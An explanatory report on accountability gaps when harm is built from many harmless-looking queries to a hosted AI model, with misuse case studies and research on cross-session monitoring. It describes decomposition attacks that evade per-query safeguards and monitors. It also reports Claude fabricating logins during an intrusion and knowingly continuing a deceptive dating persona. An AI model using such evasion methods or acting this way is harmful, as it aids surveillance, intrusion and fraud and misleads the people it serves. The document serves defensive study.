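# Accountability when harm is assembled from many small queries to another company's AI model

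## What is the accountability gap, and who are the parties to it?

Most people and organisations that use a large AI model send requests over the internet to a model running on the servers of the company that sells access to it. An aggregate harm results from many such requests combined, none of which would do any damage alone. Examples include a surveillance file on a private person, a break-in to a computer network and an unauthorised copy of the model itself. An accountability gap exists when an aggregate harm occurs and no single party meets all three conditions: it knew enough about what was going on, it had a duty to prevent the harm, and it can be made to answer for the result.

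### How people use a hosted model

The provider is the company that runs the model and answers customers' requests. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on models sold as a service, explains that this arrangement is common because few organisations have the chips, data and engineers to train and run such a model themselves. A customer opens an account and writes software that connects to the provider's API (application programming interface), the channel through which outside programs reach the model. A gateway checks which account is calling, limits how often it may call, applies the content rules and bills for the amount of text. A query is one request together with its answer, and a session is a run of related queries.

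A customer can send an AI model a series of requests without giving it any way to connect them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the model carries nothing over from one request to the next. A customer who wants a conversation sends the whole of it again each time, and can even write the model's earlier replies. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, likewise tells developers that each request to generate text is independent. Both companies will also store a conversation if the customer chooses. Even when the customer starts afresh with every request, the account links the requests in the provider's records, as long as the provider keeps those records and the customer uses only one account.

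Queries often pass through an intermediary, such as a reseller, a cloud platform that offers models from several makers, or a firm that has built an app on the model. Thousands of people can reach a model through one app maker's account. OpenAI recommends that app makers attach a scrambled identifier for the individual behind each request, but does not require it. So the provider may learn little from the name on the account about the user, meaning the person or organisation whose purpose the queries serve.

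The usual safety check assesses one query at a time. The model may decline to answer, or a classifier (a program trained to recognise prohibited content) may score the text and block it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company also sorts each request to its GPT-5 model by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels, and cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. This procedure counts only requests that look dangerous individually, so low-risk requests don't trigger it, however many there are. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company acknowledged that its existing safety systems judged every interaction individually for customers whose text it has agreed not to keep.

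### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a government agency wants a file on each of the 20,000 people on a list. It hires a contractor, which collects 50 public social media posts by each person, a million posts in all. The contractor has an account with a cloud platform that offers a provider's model. The contractor sends the model 40,000 queries, each containing one post from each of 25 people and an instruction to summarise every post in one sentence.

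Each query is an ordinary request of the kind marketing departments and newsrooms send all day. The contractor's database then sorts the sentences by author, which gives the agency 20,000 files of 50 sentences each on what these people think, where they go and whom they know. The provider can't see these files, because the contractor assembles them on its own disk and no query or answer contains one.

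The model still played a considerable part in this. At one query a second, the job takes about eleven hours. A person who spent 30 seconds reading each post would need more than 8,300 hours, or over four working years.

### What each party can say for itself

Accountability has three parts here. Knowledge means that a party knew, or could easily have found out, that the queries added up to files on people. Duty means that a law, contract or licence obliged the party to refuse or step in. The third part is that somebody else, such as a court, regulator or victim, can find the party and make it explain, stop or pay. Each of the four parties in the example can truthfully say that at least one of these is missing in its case.

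**The provider** does not know what the summaries are for. Its model handled 40,000 requests, and none mentioned the agency, the list or the files. Because the contractor used the model through a cloud platform, the provider may not even have the requests. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers of its Bedrock platform that it stores any retained inputs and outputs itself and does not share them with the outside companies that supply the models. The provider can also dispute that it has a duty, since its contracts mostly place responsibility on users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of terms of service, found that all nine providers in its sample did this. That arrangement assumes users are willing and able to check what the model produces, but in the example it gives responsibility to the people who want the harm.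 The provider can be found, though, and has money to pay with.

**The intermediary** is closer to the traffic but sees the same fragments, and how many it keeps depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS retains only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. If forty thousand summaries went unflagged, AWS would have no record of them there. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it retains all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. If a contractor spread the work evenly over three months, AWS would still never hold more than about a third of it at once. AWS makes customers responsible for their own and their end users' inputs, and for what the models generate. An app maker can face a similar duty, because OpenAI requires customers whose content it leaves out of its abuse logs to ensure that their own users follow its policies.

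**The contractor** knows nearly everything, because it collected the posts, split them up and put the summaries back together. If the terms of service forbid surveillance, it has also broken a contract, but the 20,000 people are not parties to it. The provider or the platform can close the account, but the contractor can try to open another. It will say that the posts were public and that its client drew up the list. If it is a small firm, it may have little money to pay damages.

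**The agency** wanted the files and has them. It never opened an account or agreed to any terms, so the provider's rules do not bind it directly. Whether it broke a law depends on the country. Anthropic pointed out in a February 2026 statement about the Department of War that the US government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can turn such "individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), argue in a brief supporting Anthropic that existing law does not adequately protect people from such analysis. Both documents are advocacy, and a court might find that the agency had more of a duty than they suggest, but they show that the agency has a serious defence that it broke no law.

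Nobody is likely to put the question to the agency anyway, because the 20,000 people do not know that the files exist. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "accountability gap" for a related problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own by calling a model repeatedly. The victim of a harmful agent cannot tell which account is behind the damage, and the provider, which can see the account, does not see the damage. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already link the account to the damage in a single incident, using company records and legal process, but they worry that investigators will not keep up with the number of incidents. A secret file is even harder to investigate, because it gives investigators no incident to start from.

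Users differ in which part of accountability they lack. A criminal gang that gathered personal details for fraud, in place of the agency, would plainly have a duty to refrain, since fraud is a crime. But the gang works under false names from another country, so nobody can hold it to account. An agency has a name and an address, but its duty to refrain is weak. In both cases the provider sees the same 40,000 requests for summaries.

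Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe the same pattern in AI supply chains generally. Each party can typically see and control only the components it manages, and usually no one observes the whole. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) sets out one proposed remedy, "composable" accountability, in which each layer of the chain answers for its own contribution, and documents and contracts carry the assurance from one layer to the next. Aggregate harm fits this idea awkwardly, because a summary of 25 posts passes any inspection. Percy and d'Avila Garcez also want continuous monitoring of outcomes and some accountability for users, and they have little faith in terms of service, which people rarely read and companies even more rarely monitor.

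### Many hands and machines that learn

Two older ideas are related. The first is the "problem of many hands", which Dennis Thompson described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the usual answers, which appeal to hierarchy or collective responsibility, distort the notion of moral responsibility. He proposed judging officials personally, by what they caused and what they willed. His officials all work within government, whereas the parties in the example are separate organisations. Some of these have never heard of each other, and one intends the whole result.

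The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they know about and control, and that a manufacturer can neither know nor control what a machine does once it changes its own behaviour in use. He imagined an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The maker could not have predicted this. In the surveillance example, however, the model predictably summarises posts as asked. People planned the outcome from the beginning, and the problem is that the company that could stop the work cannot see their plan.

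The provider's plea of ignorance is weaker than it first appears. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives who did not foresee a particular act are still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. OpenAI has written that harmful intentions often become clear "only when multiple interactions are viewed together". Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy for its most capable models, gives much the same reason for keeping at least 30 days of traffic by default, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as patterns that surface only across many requests. A provider that has published such statements can hardly say that it had no idea such contractors were likely, even if it did not know about this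 one.

However, some of this ignorance is at customers' request. Organisations that handle health or financial records often want a provider that keeps none of their text, and agreeing to that is quite different from the deniability Thompson had in mind. How much ignorance counts as negligent also depends on what a provider could have found out by looking, which is partly a technical question.

Thompson is less forgiving of another excuse a provider is likely to offer, that the contractor would have gone to a different provider. If that excused one provider, it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible.

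### Who gets hurt

Much aggregate harm falls on outsiders, such as the people whose information is in the files, the company whose network an intruder enters, or the targets of a fraud. They may have no account with the provider and no access to its logs. The provider has sold 40,000 queries and pays for any monitoring it adds.

In illicit distillation, someone sends a provider's model a large number of ordinary-looking questions, saves the answers and covertly trains another model on them, against the provider's terms. As in the contractor's case, the queries are harmless and the assembly happens out of the provider's sight. But here the provider is the victim, so it has a reason to investigate even without a regulator. It also holds the contract and, if the customer came to it directly, the logs. A provider may therefore work much harder to catch people copying its model than to catch people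 compiling files on strangers, even where the same tools would serve for both.

Researchers are similarly split. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers who study model stealing assume a malicious user and treat the provider as the victim, while those in other branches of security research assume a malicious third party or a prying provider. Of the 120 studies they coded, 44.2% focus on whether models behave as they should. Accountability and two other goals (whether customers get the model they paid for, and availability and cost) together make up 13.3%. Zhou and colleagues included only a representative sample of the work on model behaviour, so that work's real share of the field is probably at least as large.

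## What have documented cases looked like?

Most public knowledge of aggregate harm comes from providers' reports on some of the users they have banned. Anthropic's case studies are especially detailed. The company gives each group of users a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a large collection of these cases, covering operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that it picked the most notable and novel activity and that typical misuse looks different, so the cases are good evidence of what users have managed to do but not of how often they do it.

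### Intrusion

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

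The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as looking for weak points in a system or checking whether a login worked. It gave these jobs to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and collected the results over many sessions. Each request asked for only one job, which looked legitimate on its own because security firms do such work for clients every day. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

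Together the jobs made up a series of intrusions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack. In one sequence the company describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which ran into the thousands at the peak, at several operations per second. The percentage does not measure success. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including logins that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

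Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it does not say which signal alerted it. It then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It has not said how many accounts were involved. There were also signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, and banning Claude accounts does not remove that access.

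Some fragments of this campaign were suspicious on their own. At one technology company, Claude sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. A real security test has little use for such a ranking, so anyone who read that session would have had good reason to worry without linking it to thousands of others. Anthropic's account is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could compare with their own records.

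A smaller case gives better evidence that splitting up the work helps the user. An Iranian developer (GTG-30006) used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations to build malicious software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the same developer split the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks across later, smaller sessions. This is close to a before-and-after comparison of one user, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, and the later requests may have differed in other ways. Anthropic banned these accounts too.

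### Surveillance

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf (GTG-54009). Anthropic traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it.

One query contained about 25 social media posts and asked Claude for details such as each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each finding. The combined answers sorted people into six groups, including clergy, military, youth and diaspora, and separated government supporters from opponents. The system then produced briefings in formal Arabic, styled as government reports, with suggested counter-narratives. A second line of work created more than 255 fake social media accounts, probably for later use.

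The batches were the same size as those of the invented contractor in the previous section, but their purpose was much easier to see. The contractor asked only for neutral summaries, while these requests asked the model to guess strangers' politics and whereabouts. Such a request is suspicious on its own, although academics and pollsters sometimes send similar ones. All the activity Anthropic describes also went through one account, so nobody had to connect separate accounts to see the pattern.

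Anthropic has not said how many queries there were or what led it to the account. It caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages on real targets. Its description has some outside support from Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, which reported in 2023 on an S2T brochure, found in leaked Colombian military files, for a product with similar abilities. The brochure makes it more plausible that S2T sells such systems, but it doesn't show who was behind the account or who the customers were. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf, but nobody has named them. The project would have served their purposes, just as the work in the invented case served the agency's.

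By the time Anthropic banned it, one desk (GTG-14020) had already compiled files on religious figures. Anthropic believes the desk belonged to a Chinese intelligence operation. In a typical query, the operator supplied source material and a template to fill in, with headings for a person's China-related activities, scandals and "grab handles", an official Chinese term for exploitable leverage. The answers became files on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Some of these people were private citizens. The desk also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

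Anthropic writes in its overview that this unit once consisted of many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. In the case study, Anthropic claims only that one operator did the work of a team of analysts, and it gives no total for queries or accounts. It also doesn't explain how it found the unit, but the users hid little. One told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, and the prompts instructed the model to write from "China's standpoint".

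Other surveillance cases in the collection also involve plainly objectionable requests. A user whom Anthropic links to the Chinese police asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. When the user tried again, Claude wrote guidance that listed ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Anthropic admits that in a connected case the model complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. Better checks on single queries could fix such failures, but they would help less against an Iranian unit that had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and ended up with a list of 39 opposition accounts. Claude refused the unit's overt requests for profiling but often helped write the software for it.

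In the Axios article *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. This fits the Chinese and Iranian cases, which targeted dissidents and minorities those governments have long pursued. But cost also limits how many people a government can watch. The religious desk's files on private citizens suggest that cheaper analysis may lead governments to watch more people, though nobody has published a comparison with earlier years.

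### Fraud

A Chinese app studio (GTG-15001) ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were invented people played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

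Each query was one turn in a flirtatious chat, sent with the studio's standing instructions about the character to play. Many legitimate companion and role-play apps work this way, but their customers know they are talking to software. The studio's customers did not, and they paid for coins to keep talking. The payments and advertising were outside the conversation, so Anthropic says the deception was not visible from inside any exchange.

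Its own evidence is a little less clear-cut. The studio instructed the model never to disclose that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. A role-play app might give the same instructions to keep up the fiction, but they are at least a warning sign. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, sometimes after a customer had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and then carried on in character. Some exchanges therefore showed that a customer was being harmed, even though no single exchange revealed the whole fraud.

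The studio also divided the work among providers. Another company's small model suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to appear on video calls and make the apps look authentic. An image model made the profile pictures. Those providers saw even less of the scheme than Anthropic did.

Anthropic has not said what first drew its attention. It notes that most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access from China, and that its general defences against account abuse often catch these. It banned the studio's accounts, including its employees' accounts, and passed its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI companies. Its case study does not mention refunds for people who bought coins or legal action against the studio.

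### Distillation

The published numbers are much larger for illicit distillation, the covert copying of a model through its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these queries to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

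Anthropic's example of a possible query tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send that prompt. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Together, these exchanges produced training material for a competing model.

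To work out who was responsible, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says the metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

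Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In a letter to US senators dated 10 June 2026, which Reuters (2026) saw, it alleged that they had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, it was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added. The first figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second about 1.6 million. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

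Anthropic's September collection contains figures for several other companies as well.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day stretch |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
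| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day stretch |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

These totals are less exact than they look. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi because the companies used the same resellers, which makes it harder to attribute each exchange to one company. Moonshot and DeepSeek also relayed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so part of their traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude.

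The number of queries per account varied greatly. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million queries in a day, or about 850 each. An automated programming tool in heavy use might also send that many. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 a day, which is unremarkable even for a person typing.

OpenAI has reported a campaign with even less activity per user. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model does before it answers and that OpenAI largely withholds from customers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and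 OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation. It banned the accounts and fixed the flaw the prompts had exploited.

No limit on how much one customer may send would have stopped those 4,000 users, but their prompts all tried to extract the hidden reasoning, and OpenAI could search for that. Alibaba's queries also had a common feature, because its system added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. The example prompt about data analysis has no such feature, and with prompts like that the provider has to rely much more on volume and on connections between accounts.

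It is unclear how much the copying achieved. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to help train three generations of Qwen. Anthropic also says that its own research found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Neither claim shows how good the Qwen models would have been without the copied material.

### How the accused have answered

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment and had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, criticized the accusation in the Global Times. He said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later also accused SenseTime,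 saying it had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It was responding to American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In September, the ministry said that US officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

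The argument that everyone distils has some force, but it doesn't answer the allegation about accounts. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and Fortune (2026) placed the February accusations in a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic also says that the resellers who supplied these companies opened accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen credentials. If so, that was fraud, whatever the companies did with the answers. The accused could specifically deny this if it is false, but the published replies from the ministry and from Tian concentrate on the technique and on American motives.

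The public has to take much of the evidence on trust. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the American claims about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September collection has since added dates, totals and descriptions of methods, but not the underlying logs. OpenAI has offered less. It blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity, but Johnson notes that it cited no technical evidence. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons.

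Both companies also have an interest in making these accusations, since the accused are their competitors. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also accuse six Chinese firms of distillation in a joint advisory, and five of the six are on Anthropic's September list. But the agencies may have used the providers' own records, and their government is a party to the dispute with China. Large-scale extraction through fake accounts very probably took place. Two providers and three agencies describe similar methods, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that errors in it would embarrass the company. The exact totals, and which company ran each campaign, are less certain.

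### After the ban

A ban was the usual penalty in all four kinds of case. Anthropic also often passed information to the authorities, which may lead to prosecutions that nobody has announced yet. Bans interrupted users' work, but several users carried on. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic exposed in February, all reappear in its September collection. DeepSeek's figure rose from 150,000 exchanges in the first announcement to over 12 million in two weeks of July.

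Smaller operators also recover after being shut out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that supplied Claude to virus researchers in countries where the company does not offer it. The operator was back within days, and some of its customers kept reaching Claude through services whose text Anthropic had agreed not to store. Klein told Axios that other users have moved to open-source models, which people can run on their own machines without a provider monitoring their use.

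Sometimes the AI company closes an account only after the work is finished. A consultant in Mali used a single Claude subscription to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models in Mali, and Anthropic acknowledges that closing the consultant's account had no effect on it.

In the espionage case, Anthropic contacted affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. Its case studies do not mention telling the individuals in the religious desk's files or the customers of the dating apps. There may be good reasons not to tell them, since a provider may have only a name in a foreign language and no safe way to reach the person.

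### Cases that nobody has written up

Providers can only describe what they have found, and many of the users they found had told the model what they were doing. The religious desk's templates included requests for leverage over people. A Russian purchasing manager (GTG-27006) used Claude to obtain goods for government and defence customers despite European trade controls. His requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers were "individually mundane", in Anthropic's words, but he also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described how to get round the controls.

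Users who reveal less are presumably harder to catch, so the published cases probably make aggregate harm look easier to recognise than it is. The cases also depend on what providers look for. Anthropic has built classifiers specifically for distillation, which threatens its own business, and it can count that traffic to the nearest million or better. It gives no comparable total for either of the main surveillance cases. There may have been less surveillance traffic, or Anthropic may have measured it less closely.

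Sometimes a provider learns of a case only through a tip from another provider. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious activity on its own platform, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya, in batches of exactly 50. The user had explicitly instructed Claude to make the posts look spontaneous.

A search by Anthropic suggests how much ordinary activity surrounds such cases. The company looked at 30 days of traffic connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts in the life sciences. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had already singled out this group for suspicion. Some could have had both peaceful and military uses.

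## How well can a provider recognise a harmful pattern across small queries?

A provider has to compare queries to find harmful users who can't be identified from a single request. Its chances of finding them depend on what it has stored, which queries it can link, and how rare harmful users are among its customers.

### From checking a query to checking a user

A check on single queries takes no account of earlier ones, and most fragments of a harmful project pass it. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each of 600 harmful goals into five neutrally worded questions, which they put to eight AI models. The models answered about 90 percent of the questions without objection, held back part of the answer to 7 percent and refused 3 percent outright.

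Stateful monitoring means checking a query in the light of earlier queries. It involves five steps:

1. The provider stores something about each query, which may be the full text, a short description or only a suspicion score.
2. It links the records that belong to one user or project. The account is the usual link, but payment details, network addresses and the content of the queries can also serve.
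3. It adds up the evidence. A slightly suspicious query raises the user's total a little, and a reassuring one lowers it.
4. It compares the total with a threshold. A low threshold catches more harmful users and also more honest ones.
5. A person, or a more capable model, reviews the history of anyone over the threshold and decides whether to do nothing, send a warning or close the account.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested how much it matters whether a model can see a whole project at once. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, in 1,080 runs, and counted a run as a success for the attacker if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. The attacker succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all the parts arrived in one message, 26% when they arrived one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its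 own session. On average, the models refused less when they saw less of the project, but two of the nine showed no meaningful increase in attacker success.

### Why rare users are hard to find

Suppose that one account in 10,000 is harmful, and that each query in an account's history is 1.2 times as likely to appear in a harmful project as in a benign one. Before the provider looks at any queries, the odds that the account is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The provider can update these odds with Bayes' rule, multiplying them by 1.2 for each query it links to the account. After n queries, the odds are 1.2^n to 9,999.

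| Linked queries | Chance that the account is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | about 1 in 8,300 |
| 5 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 25 | about 1 in 106 |
| 51 | about even |
| 63 | about 91% |
| 76 | about 99% |

The provider learns almost nothing from one query, or even five. But if each query multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by 1.2, then 51 queries multiply them by about 10,900, which is enough to offset the rarity of harmful accounts. Another 25 queries make it nearly certain that the account is harmful. The provider can therefore recognise the pattern without any single damning query, provided it has kept and linked all the queries.

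This multiplication assumes that the queries are independent, meaning that one query gives no hint of the next, either among harmful projects or among benign ones. Real queries are rarely like that. Someone who asks one question about network security will often ask 50 more because it is their job. If the 51 queries fall into ten groups of near copies, each group may provide little more evidence than a single query. Ten independent queries multiply the odds by only about six, which leaves the chance at about 1 in 1,600. A provider that treated all 51 as independent would badly overestimate the risk from a repetitive but honest customer.

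The calculation also assumes that each query carries some evidence. The contractor in the invented surveillance case asked for one-sentence summaries of social media posts. If marketing departments send such requests just as often as surveillance contractors do, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change, even after 40,000 queries. A multiplier of just 1.01 would bring the odds to about even after roughly 930 independent queries, but the contractor's queries are far from independent because they all follow one template.

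If the provider closed every account that reached 51 such queries, nearly half of the closed accounts would belong to honest people. On a service with a million accounts, 100 of them harmful, a detector that catches 90 percent of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones would flag 90 harmful accounts and 9,999 honest ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be harmful, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours.

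An honest customer who sets off a false alarm may lose access mid-project or have a stranger read their private text. Much of this harm would fall on people whose ordinary work looks like misuse, such as security testers, virologists and journalists who cover extremist groups. Review protects them from a wrongful ban, but it requires someone to look through their history.

The figure of one account in 10,000 is only an illustration. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish how common such attacks are in real traffic, because that would require private logs they cannot get. If the true figure were one in 100, reaching even odds would take about 26 of the queries in the example. At one in a million, it would take about 76.

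### How much a user's history helps

To test a detector, researchers need harmful projects that are hard enough to require a strong model and objectionable enough that the model would refuse a direct request. Most older test questions are either too easy or too innocuous. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that strong models agreed on, safety-trained models refused and small models got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

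On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. When a small model asked GPT-5 smaller questions and combined the answers, the success rate was 50.6%. On its own, the small model did about as well as random guessing, so most of the useful knowledge came from GPT-5.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell these smaller questions from similar ones that came from science questions models answer freely. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta, scored 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of this kind. It did better on jailbreaks, prompts worded to trick a model into breaking its rules, scoring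 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

The stateful defence keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gives them to a model, which judges the user as a whole. The test histories ranged from 10 to 400 prompts. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model. The method needs only one extra call to a model and a short list of stored prompts.

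These gains are well below what the multiplication rule would predict. If the detector's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 would mean that each harmful query multiplied the odds that the user was harmful by about 1.65 on average. Thirty independent queries of that strength would separate harmful from honest users almost perfectly. In the test, however, harmful users also sent harmless prompts, and the prompts probably overlapped in what they revealed. The gain also depended on which model was the judge, with the larger model gaining five times as much as the smaller one from the same stored prompts.

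Isak and Dressman argue that a provider should record the attack components each user has obtained, even those that look harmless on their own. A login page, for example, is harmless until the same user also has an email that lures people to it. A provider that keeps only suspicious material must judge each piece before it knows what the user will combine it with. Their detector, also called Magnet, uses lists written by experts of the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model checks the assistant's answers for these components and adds any it finds to the user's record. Components stay on the record, repeats add nothing, and the system flags the user once the record covers a large enough share of any one attack. It ignores the user's stated reasons, since anyone can claim to be a student.

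In a test on 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session alone found 44.6% of the harmful scenarios. Another, which picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions, found 72.0%. Magnet, which also looks across sessions, found 75.0%. About 95% of each detector's alarms were correct. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and Magnet's design added only three percentage points. In a harder test with cluttered histories, Magnet found between 62% and 73% of the harmful scenarios, while the detector that picked suspicious messages found as few as 43%.

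Reviewers can also check flags based on Magnet's list. A flag means that a user has, say, four of the five components of a phishing kit, and a reviewer can open the sessions to see whether that is true. An honest user could contest such a finding far more easily than an unexplained score.

Liao and colleagues worked on a different part of the problem, finding the relevant past queries. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry in one session, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. An ordinary search tool matches wording and subject, so it may not connect these questions. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to recognise questions that serve the same goal. For each new query, it retrieves the closest matches from a store of past queries, and a second model judges the whole set.

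Four models served as judges. They recognised 39 to 54 percent of harmful projects when given one retrieved query, and 59 to 77 percent when given five. With five queries, 86 to 95 percent of their alarms were correct. The largest judge raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most harmful projects, so a larger model is not necessarily a better monitor.

### From test sets to real traffic

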